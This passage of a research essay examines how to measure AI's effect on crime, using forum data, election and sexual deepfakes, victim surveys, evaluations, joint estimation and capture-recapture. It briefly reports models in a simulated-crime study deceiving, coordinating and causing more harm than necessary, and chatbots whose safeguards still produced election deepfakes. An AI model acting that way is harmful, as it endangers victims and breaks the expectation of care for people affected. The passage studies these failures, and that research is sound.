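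Criminals who work in closed groups don't show up on open forums, and someone with a profitable method has good reason not to post it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a market for useful AI tools would probably have appeared on the forums anyway. They later added data up to July 2026, which showed much wider use of Claude for ordinary programming but no major disruption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September, two months after those data end. If slow adoption explains the earlier lack of disruption, we would expect a rise like this to follow.

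Grok provides a rough test of safeguards. In 2023, a forum seller was charging $1 for a fake nude, which suggests that making one was still enough trouble that people would pay for it. By early 2026, X users were making millions of sexualised images with Grok's one-click editing. Grok combined weak safeguards with easy editing, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of either one alone. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for such images, since a high price would suggest that safeguards were making them harder to produce.

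### Why didn't deepfakes decide the elections?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in 2024 elections. Half of the 78 cases were not meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that someone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for at most a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count of American election misinformation in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited clips, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

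That suggests AI mostly replaced other methods, if the databases aren't missing too many cases. A similar list has 133 entries instead of 78, though it covers a longer period. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* points out that the media focus on deepfakes of national politicians, so local races may have more unrecorded cases.

Cheap production of fakes would have mattered little if fakes don't change votes. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tools. They review an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. They also describe an experiment that exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. An evaluator could therefore have been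 right that a model makes convincing videos while the forecaster was wrong about their effect on voters. None of the six explanations in the table quite covers this, because the error lies in converting the evaluation into a forecast.

Lawfare attributes the quiet elections partly to AI companies' voluntary measures to find and stop misuse. Raza rejects a similar argument about deepfake detectors. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users identified the best-known fakes, and there is no record of fakes that detectors suppressed before they could do damage. This is a fair reply about detectors, but it doesn't apply to safeguards in the models themselves, because a chatbot that refuses a request leaves no fake for a journalist to find.

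The 2026 US midterms were a better test. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, still found significant flaws in chatbots' safeguards that October (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Yet Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads didn't sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas.

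If slow adoption had been the main reason for the calm in 2024, the midterms should have looked different. But election results alone can't measure the ads' effect. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 per cent of the ads, and the party lost heavily, but it might have lost by more without the ads. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show the ads to a random half of its target voters and compare the two halves. The midterms also don't rule out the event that Farid described, because a fake recording released secretly on the eve of a close election is very different from months of open advertising. On the evidence so far, the difficulty of persuading voters explains the absence of a disaster better than safeguards or slow adoption do.

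### When harm appears that evaluators didn't flag

Sexual deepfakes are the opposite case, although they were foreseeable. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted face-swapped celebrity pornography on Reddit in 2017. An evaluator could have shown then that software could make such images, but could not have predicted from that result when schoolchildren would start making them, because the main changes since have been in price, effort and access.

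Evaluators who concentrate on the newest models from the largest companies are often testing the wrong systems. In the incidents Li and colleagues analysed, every nudify tool whose underlying model they could identify used an open-source one, such as Stable Diffusion. Grok is an important exception, since it came from a major developer and was an obvious system to examine. An evaluator could have discovered the problem by uploading a few pictures with the subjects' consent, but that test was missing.

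The choice of skills tested is a bigger problem. Tests of dangerous capabilities usually look for the hardest task a model can complete, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Removing someone's clothes in a photograph is easy, and it does harm because thousands of people can do it. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which put models in simulated crimes, criticises the emphasis on biology, cybersecurity and code for a different reason. The models' most sophisticated behaviour was in deception and coordination, which tests of technical skill don't measure. The simulation also found that models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their actions about equally well, but Haiku caused more harm than necessary 18.3 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent for Sonnet.

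Evaluators' scenarios also tend to feature fraudsters, hackers, organised gangs and spies, whereas many people who make fake nudes are teenagers who want to impress or humiliate someone they know. These teenagers won't spend a week trying to get around a safeguard. Of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied, 198 involved malicious use, but only 13 involved a failed safeguard and 19 a model's weakness against adversarial prompts. The last two numbers may be too low, since news reports rarely explain how an offender obtained an image. Still, they are a reason to test what a user gets by asking plainly, as well as what an expert gets after hours of trying.

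One remedy is to start from recorded harm. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, proposes a child-safety evaluation based on expert guidance and real incidents, because categories derived from theory or regulation may not match what goes wrong in practice. This method would probably have put fake nudes into evaluations sooner. But it can't include harms that have never happened, and it would carry over the biases of incident databases, which overrepresent celebrity victims and underrepresent schoolgirls. Youth surveys could correct some of that bias.

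### Which source deserves priority?

A strong argument for trusting surveys over evaluations is that when a survey counts a victim, every step between capability and harm has already happened. A forecaster who starts from an evaluation has to guess those steps, and the guesses about political deepfakes and adversarial examples were poor. Evaluation scores can also mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that safety benchmark scores often improve simply because models become more capable, which lets developers present capability gains as reductions in risk.

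Surveys describe harm that has already happened. An analyst who relied on the forum data in July 2026 would have seen no major disruption and would not have expected the rise in attacks that autumn. Raza accepts that little harm in 2024 doesn't guarantee little harm in 2028. A society can wait for the figures on a crime like card fraud and correct its mistake the following year, but that isn't an acceptable way to learn about an engineered virus.

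One argument for giving evaluations priority is that evaluators can test a model before its release, when the developer can still add safeguards or hold it back. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments already rely partly on such tests for these decisions. Uplift trials can also measure what AI adds, which victim surveys can't do. Finally, evaluations cover crimes whose victims don't know about them, such as a fake nude that its maker never shares.

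Evaluations only provide evidence about what they test, and a clean result can mean very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts. A model that responded harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all 520, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. A model that responded harmfully to one prompt in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time, yet ten million such requests from the public would produce about 1,000 harmful responses. By the paper's calculation, a clean result outweighs a single observed harm when the harm rate is 1 per cent, but the observed harm counts for more below a certain rate. Small drug trials once misled regulators in the same way when they found no serious side effects from drugs such as thalidomide, which later caused them.

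Whether predictions or observed harm should take priority depends on the dispute. A well-designed test should outweigh a survey that found no victims when the question is whether a model can do something. For estimating how many people have already lost money to scammers, a good survey should outweigh any forecast. When a failure is rare, a reproducible case of harm should outweigh an evaluation that found no problems. Disputes about next year's crime are harder to settle because forecasters have to judge whether the conditions behind last year's survey will last.

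Funding decisions depend on what further work would add as well as on the size of each risk. Raza argues for shifting research towards intimate images. With 276 papers on political deepfakes and one on intimate images, the next paper on intimate images will probably do more good, even if the two threats are equally serious. The same reasoning could favour evaluations where surveys are plentiful. Another poll about whether people fear AI crime would add much less than a trial comparing a scammer's usual script with one that AI had improved.

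## How can evaluations and surveys be combined into one estimate?

A forecaster might expect AI to raise the number of scam victims by 20 per cent in a year, and a survey might then find a rise of 5 per cent. Joint estimation combines the two figures, giving more weight to the more precise one. The capability evaluation and estimates of adoption supply a prior, which is a range of plausible values for AI's effect before anyone has seen the survey. The survey supplies the data, and a measurement model links the two by describing how the survey's figure could differ from AI's true effect.

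### A forecast of 20 per cent and a survey result of 5

The arithmetic is simplest on a log scale, because causes of crime tend to multiply one another. A 20 per cent rise becomes ln 1.20, or 0.182, and a 5 per cent rise becomes 0.049. The measurement model is:

survey's log change = AI's effect + bias and unrelated trends + sampling error

In this example, the prior for AI's effect is 0.182 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives a 90 per cent range of about −1.5 to 46 per cent. The survey has a sampling error of 0.08. Bias and unrelated trends add an error of 0.10, which is equally likely to raise or lower the figure. The squares of independent errors add, so the survey's total error as a measurement of AI's effect is √(0.08² + 0.10²), or 0.128.

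Each source gets a weight of one divided by its squared error, which is 69.4 for the prior and 61.0 for the survey:

combined effect = (69.4 × 0.182 + 61.0 × 0.049) / (69.4 + 61.0) = 0.120

The standard deviation of this estimate is 1/√130.4, or 0.088. Converted back to percentages, the estimate is that AI raised victimization by about 13 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from about −2 to 30 per cent.

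An analyst who left out the bias term would get about 9 per cent, because the survey's share of the total weight would rise from 47 to 69 per cent. That analyst would be assuming that only AI and chance could have changed the number of victims. The choice of bias term matters even more to someone who needs to know whether AI's effect exceeds a limit such as 20 per cent. Before the survey, the chance of that was 50 per cent:

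| Error allowed for bias and unrelated trends | Weight on the survey | Estimated effect of AI (90% interval) | Chance that the effect exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 9% (−2 to 22%) | 8% |
| 0.10 | 47% | 13% (−2 to 30%) | 24% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 17% (−2 to 40%) | 42% |

### Where the inputs come from

A prior of 20 per cent could come from an estimate that 40 per cent of scammers will adopt a tool that makes them 50 per cent more successful. If each figure could be off by a factor of two, the effect would range from about 8 to 53 per cent. The example's prior is about as wide, but it also allows for a slight fall, which could happen if AI helped banks more than scammers. The adoption figure is probably less reliable than the success figure. When Murray and colleagues asked nine experts about AI's effect on cyberattacks, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as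 the number of attackers, than about the chance of success.

The sampling error of 0.08 corresponds to about 310 victims in each of two waves, roughly the number expected from a survey of Gallup's size. The error also depends on whether the survey counts incidents or victims. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) reports that fraud incidents rose from 4.2 to 4.5 million in the year to March 2026, a change that was not statistically significant. The number of fraud victims rose by 10 per cent, which ONS does describe as an increase. A few people who suffer many frauds can greatly change the incident count, so a forecaster should usually predict the number of victims.

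The bias term is mostly judgement, and 0.10 may be too small. Surveyed fraud in England and Wales rose by 31 per cent in the year to March 2025, which is 0.27 on the log scale. Unless AI caused much of that rise, unrelated trends can be far larger than the example allows, and the last row of the table is more realistic. Interviewing more people would not help much, because even with an unlimited sample, a bias term of 0.10 would leave an interval from −2 to 26 per cent.

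In education and social policy, researchers can measure this kind of error by comparing observational studies with randomised experiments on the same question. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) pools 39 such comparisons and sorts them by design features, such as whether researchers had measured the outcome beforehand and whether the comparison group was local. There seems to be no similar collection for AI and crime.

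The model should include any bias whose direction the analyst knows. Suppose new payment checks probably cut scams by 5 per cent that year. The survey's 5 per cent rise then implies that other causes raised scams by about 10.5 per cent, and the combined estimate becomes 15 per cent. The measurement model should also include the Rogan–Gladen correction for false answers.

If the survey counts scams that victims attribute to AI, changes in the recognition rate, the share of AI-enabled scams that victims recognise as such, also affect the estimate. For example, if these reports doubled in a year while the recognition rate rose or fell by a factor of up to 1.6, the true number of AI-enabled scams may have risen by as little as 25 per cent or more than tripled. This range ignores scams that victims wrongly attribute to AI. Even the true number would not show how many of those scams happened because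 of AI.

The formula can also hide a serious conflict between the sources. If the survey had found a 30 per cent fall, the combined estimate would be a 7 per cent fall, and its standard deviation would still be 0.088. But the two sources would be about three standard deviations apart, which suggests that one of them is wrong. The analyst should then look for the mistake instead of averaging. The sources must also be independent. A forecaster who used last year's survey wave to set the prior can't count the same answers again as data.

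### Before and after ChatGPT

A better research design could shrink the bias term by separating AI's effect from other trends. The simplest design compares crime before and after a tool appears. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this for ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. They fitted a straight line to weekly reports before that date and let its level and slope change afterwards.

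The first data set was AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks or spam. Weekly reports jumped by 1.12 million (95 per cent interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), to about a quarter above the earlier trend. On Chainabuse, a site for reporting cryptocurrency scams, weekly reports jumped by 722, or about three-quarters.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without ChatGPT, which is doubtful. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and its many worried customers may have attracted scammers or started reporting them. Luu and Samuel got similar results after controlling for the price of Bitcoin, but the price doesn't measure either change. AbuseIPDB also accepts reports from automated security systems, so a few large new contributors could raise its count even if attacks didn't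 increase.

The shape of the change is also odd, because the slope should have become steeper if criminals had adopted ChatGPT gradually. It did on Chainabuse, but on AbuseIPDB it became slightly flatter, a change that was not significant. Luu and Samuel note that a control series, meaning data on something ChatGPT should not affect, would strengthen this kind of analysis, but they did not use one. Another useful check would be to run the same model on dozens of other dates to see whether the jump in November 2022 is unusually large.

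### Comparing places and groups

Difference-in-differences designs take the change in a place where a tool became available or unavailable and subtract the change in a place where its availability did not change. This assumes that the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which made such a comparison possible. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) compared Italy with France and Austria, where ChatGPT remained available, and found that Italian developers became less likely to release new software during the ban.

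The same comparison would not work for scams, because the criminals are often in another country. Blocking ChatGPT in Italy did not stop a scammer in Myanmar from using it to write to Italians. The four-week ban was also too short. If 6 per cent of people lose money to scams in a year, a survey as large as the one in England and Wales would include only about 150 victims from the period of the ban.

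Nudify apps are a better subject because the person who makes the image and the person in it often attend the same school. Suppose one state blocks the apps, and the share of pupils who report a fake nude falls from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, while the share in a neighbouring state rises from 3.0 to 3.3 per cent. The first state's rate is 0.9 times its old level and the second's is 1.1 times, so the block's estimated effect is 0.9/1.1, a reduction of 18 per cent.

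That estimate would be too small if pupils got around the block with a VPN or kept using apps they had already installed. It would be too large if the state had acted after an unusually bad year, since the rate would probably have fallen anyway. Publicity about the new law could also make victims more willing to report, which would hide some of the reduction.

Researchers could compare language groups in a similar way. Scam compounds use AI to write in languages their workers don't speak, so fraud against Portuguese speakers might have grown faster than fraud against people the compounds could already reach. But if the compounds moved workers from English-speaking victims to Portuguese-speaking ones, the comparison would exaggerate AI's effect, because it would count the fall in one group as well as the rise in the other.

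These designs also need larger samples. In the worked example, adding a comparison group with the same number of victims would raise the sampling error from 0.08 to 0.113. If the comparison halved the bias term to 0.05, the survey's total error would be 0.124, only slightly below the original 0.128.

### Comparing crimes

Researchers can also compare a crime that AI should make easier with a similar one that it should not. For example, they might compare phone impersonation with doorstep fraud, in which the criminal turns up in person. If impersonation rises by 15 per cent and doorstep fraud by 10, the estimated effect of AI is 1.15/1.10, or an increase of about 5 per cent. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* describes a study that used the same logic to compare freelance services with high and low exposure to AI.

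The comparison assumes that everything except AI affects both crimes equally. A new bank check on transfers would reduce impersonation but not doorstep fraud paid in cash, and AI's effect would look too small. Criminals can also switch from one crime to the other. Suppose each crime has 1,000 victims, and then some doorstep fraudsters start using the phone instead because of AI. If impersonation rises to 1,100 victims and doorstep fraud falls to 900, the method gives a 22 per cent rise even though the total is unchanged. It's also getting harder to find a crime that AI doesn't affect, since even a doorstep fraudster may use a chatbot to choose a street or forge an identity card.

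### Estimating hidden victims from overlapping lists

Overlapping lists can help to estimate how many victims no one has counted. Suppose the police know of 400 victims of fake nudes in a region, a hotline knows of 300, and 60 people are on both lists. The hotline therefore knows 15 per cent of the victims on the police list. If it knows the same share of all victims, the total is 300/0.15, or 2,000:

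total = (first list × second list) / number on both

Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. When researchers use several lists, they call it multiple systems estimation. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) gives the usual assumptions for capture–recapture with two lists, a sample and an official record. The sample must represent the whole hidden population, everyone in that population must be equally likely to appear in the record, and researchers must be able to recognise the same person in both.

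The second assumption is the least likely to hold. If police refer victims to the hotline and the overlap is 120 instead of 60, the estimate falls to 1,000. If girls go to the hotline and boys to the police, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Victims who don't know about the image can't appear on any list, so the method misses them.

Matching people also threatens their privacy. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* describes a code that records only whether each of the last few digits of a phone number is odd or even, and whether it is above or below 4.5. Seven digits give 16,384 possible codes, so comparing a list of 400 people with a list of 300 would produce about seven false matches. Five digits would produce about 117, which would lower the estimated total from 2,000 to below 700.

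Researchers dispute how well the method counts victims of modern slavery. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, used it to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013, several times the number on the lists. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) cites a 2019 critique in which Whitehead and colleagues called such estimates unreliable, along with a rebuttal and a reply to that rebuttal. Researchers have also applied the method to trafficking in the Netherlands and deaths in Peru's armed conflict, according to *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). With more than two lists, researchers can model some of the dependence between lists, but they must still assume that people on no list follow the same pattern as the rest.

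A national crime survey is usually too small to serve as one of the lists. The England and Wales survey interviews about one adult in 1,600, so it would include, on average, fewer than one of the 956 people whose fraud reports mentioned AI. Lists from banks, police and hotlines would overlap more. Analysts should match all fraud victims across lists before deciding which cases involved AI, because a bank and a police force may label the same case differently.

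### Asking better questions

An interviewer who begins by talking about deepfakes may lead people to overreport AI use. It's better to ask first what happened: whether the caller sounded like someone the victim knew, whether that person later denied making the call, and whether the victim saw the caller on video. The interviewer should ask for the victim's opinion about AI last. Researchers can then judge the evidence for AI by the same rules in every survey wave. Asking a random half of the sample about AI first would show how much the order matters.

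Survey questions should keep the same wording from one wave to the next. New questions probably distorted the domestic abuse figures for the year to March 2026, and ONS says that changes in wording also inflated that year's rise in anti-social behaviour. If researchers have to change a question about AI, they can give the old version to a random half of one wave's respondents and the new version to the other half. The difference between the halves shows how much of any jump is due to the wording.

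Forensic checks on some victims' messages or recordings would help with recognition. Suppose 60 of 400 fraud victims say AI was involved and 340 say it wasn't. Specialists examine 50 cases from each group and find AI in 35 of the first 50 and 10 of the second:

AI-enabled frauds = 60 × 70% + 340 × 20% = 42 + 68 = 110

That is 27.5 per cent of the victims, compared with the 15 per cent who suspected AI. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 18 to 37 per cent, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 340 who said no, so specialists should check more of them. But many victims will have deleted their messages or have no recording of the call. Detection software is unreliable, and polished text may leave no trace of AI. Researchers can't collect sexual images of children. The checks would work best where there is other evidence, such as a seized phone or the records of a voice-cloning company.

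List experiments are meant for questions that people may be afraid to answer. In *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a random half of the respondents saw a list of three wartime experiences, such as having to leave home, and the other half saw the same three plus sexual violence. Respondents said only how many of these had happened to them. If the averages were 1.2 and 1.3, the estimated prevalence of sexual violence would be 10 per cent, although no one had disclosed it individually.

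A list experiment could in principle also measure how many people make fake nudes, but it would need an enormous sample. In the ten-country survey of 16,000 people, 1.8 per cent admitted some involvement in making or spreading such images (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024, *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*). A direct question in a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. A list experiment of the same size would have a margin of about 2.7 points if it used three harmless items that each applied independently to half the respondents, and that margin is larger than the 1.8 per cent it would be trying to measure.

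Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that embarrassment or fear usually distorted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points. They concluded that direct questions are far more accurate than list experiments at typical sample sizes. Ten points would be a huge error for an act that 2 per cent of people admit. But they argue that people hide the truth only if they have someone in mind who might learn their answer, disapprove and make them suffer for it. A boy who answers privately and anonymously has less reason to lie than one whose teacher collects the form.

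List experiments can fail even in large samples. Kotsadam and Løvgren (2025), in *Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments*, tried two in Norway's crime victimization survey, with more than 24,000 respondents. In both, adding an item about domestic violence lowered the average count, which implies a negative number of victims. Respondents may have given a lower number to avoid any association with violence.

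Other indirect methods have similar problems. In one version of the randomized response technique, respondents secretly toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If the true rate is 1.8 per cent, 50.9 per cent should say yes. But if only one in 25 of those who got heads refused to say yes, the estimate would be about −2 per cent. *More is not always better* questions whether all respondents understand the procedure or trust it. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, had more success in Egypt with a "ballot-bag", a technique modelled on the secret ballot. Its estimates of irregular migration were close to those of a list experiment but much more precise. For fake nudes, a private direct question is the best starting point, and a ballot-bag would be worth testing in schools.

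### GovAI's expert panel

Lukosiute and colleagues, who concluded that damage totals can't reveal AI's effect, propose a different way to combine evidence. Researchers would choose a set of attack chains, the sequences of steps in typical cybercrimes, and weight them by their share of total damage. For each type of crime, they would track measurable signals, such as AI-generated code in malware, changes in the workforce of scam compounds, or more sophisticated attacks in security companies' data. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would meet periodically to judge whether AI's cumulative effect had crossed a threshold, for example a 20 per cent rise in damage from one type of crime.

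Some of these signals already exist, but they can be hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues sorted cybercrime forum threads into 122 topics and counted the monthly threads on each. Discussion of AI and employment rose sharply around the releases of Claude 4 and GPT-5, which may show only that criminals share the common worry about their jobs. The workforce signal could rise or fall. Lukosiute and colleagues observe that AI could reduce the demand for trafficked scam workers by replacing them, or increase it by making each one more productive.

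AI companies can supply information that surveys can't. For example, Anthropic scores misuse of its models by combining the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. A panel could track these scores monthly, but they cover only one company's customers and partly reflect how well that company detects misuse.

The proposed panel has clear advantages over surveys because it can meet within weeks of a model's release and consider attacks on companies, which household surveys exclude. The National Academies have already convened experts on this subject for *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation that includes a chapter on measuring risk and capability. A standing panel could also learn from its mistakes. It could combine its signals consistently by using a Bayesian network like the one in *Toward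 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which draws on benchmarks and tests by simulated attackers.

The panel's main weakness is that its results would be hard to check. If damage totals are too uncertain to show a 20 per cent rise, they are also too uncertain to show that a 20 per cent rise in the panel's estimate is wrong. The weights depend on the same uncertain damage estimates. Weighting by money lost would also give almost no weight to fake nudes, because most of their victims lose no money.

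For common crimes, surveys can provide the missing check on expert judgement. Murray's experts disagreed most about quantities, and surveys measure the number of victims fairly well. The panel could publish its estimate of AI's effect on the number of scam victims as a prior, and statisticians could update it when the survey results arrive. For ransomware and other attacks that surveys rarely capture, the panel's judgement may be the best estimate available.

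### Registering forecasts before the results

Official statisticians announce their release dates in advance, which makes it easy to publish a forecast before the results. In July 2026, for instance, ONS said it would release its next crime figures on 22 October. Forecasters could record their predictions in a public, time-stamped registry before that day.

The registered interval should allow for bias, unrelated trends and sampling error as well as uncertainty about AI's effect. In the worked example, that gives a 90 per cent interval from a 10 per cent fall to a 60 per cent rise.

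Suppose a rival forecaster predicts that AI will have no effect, and allows for the same survey errors. The survey's 5 per cent rise falls inside both forecasters' intervals, so counting hits would not show which forecast is better. Comparing the probabilities they gave to a result near 5 per cent is more informative. The rival gave it about 1.7 times as much probability, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now put the odds at 63 to 37 in the rival's favour. This is weak evidence, and it would take several more results like it to decide between them with confidence.

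Forecasts for ten types of fraud in the same year would not be ten independent tests, because one new banking rule could make all of them wrong. Forecasts spread over several years and countries would be more independent.

Forecasters should also register the size of the bias term in advance. An analyst who chose it after seeing the 5 per cent result could defend reporting that AI had raised victimization by either 9 or 17 per cent.
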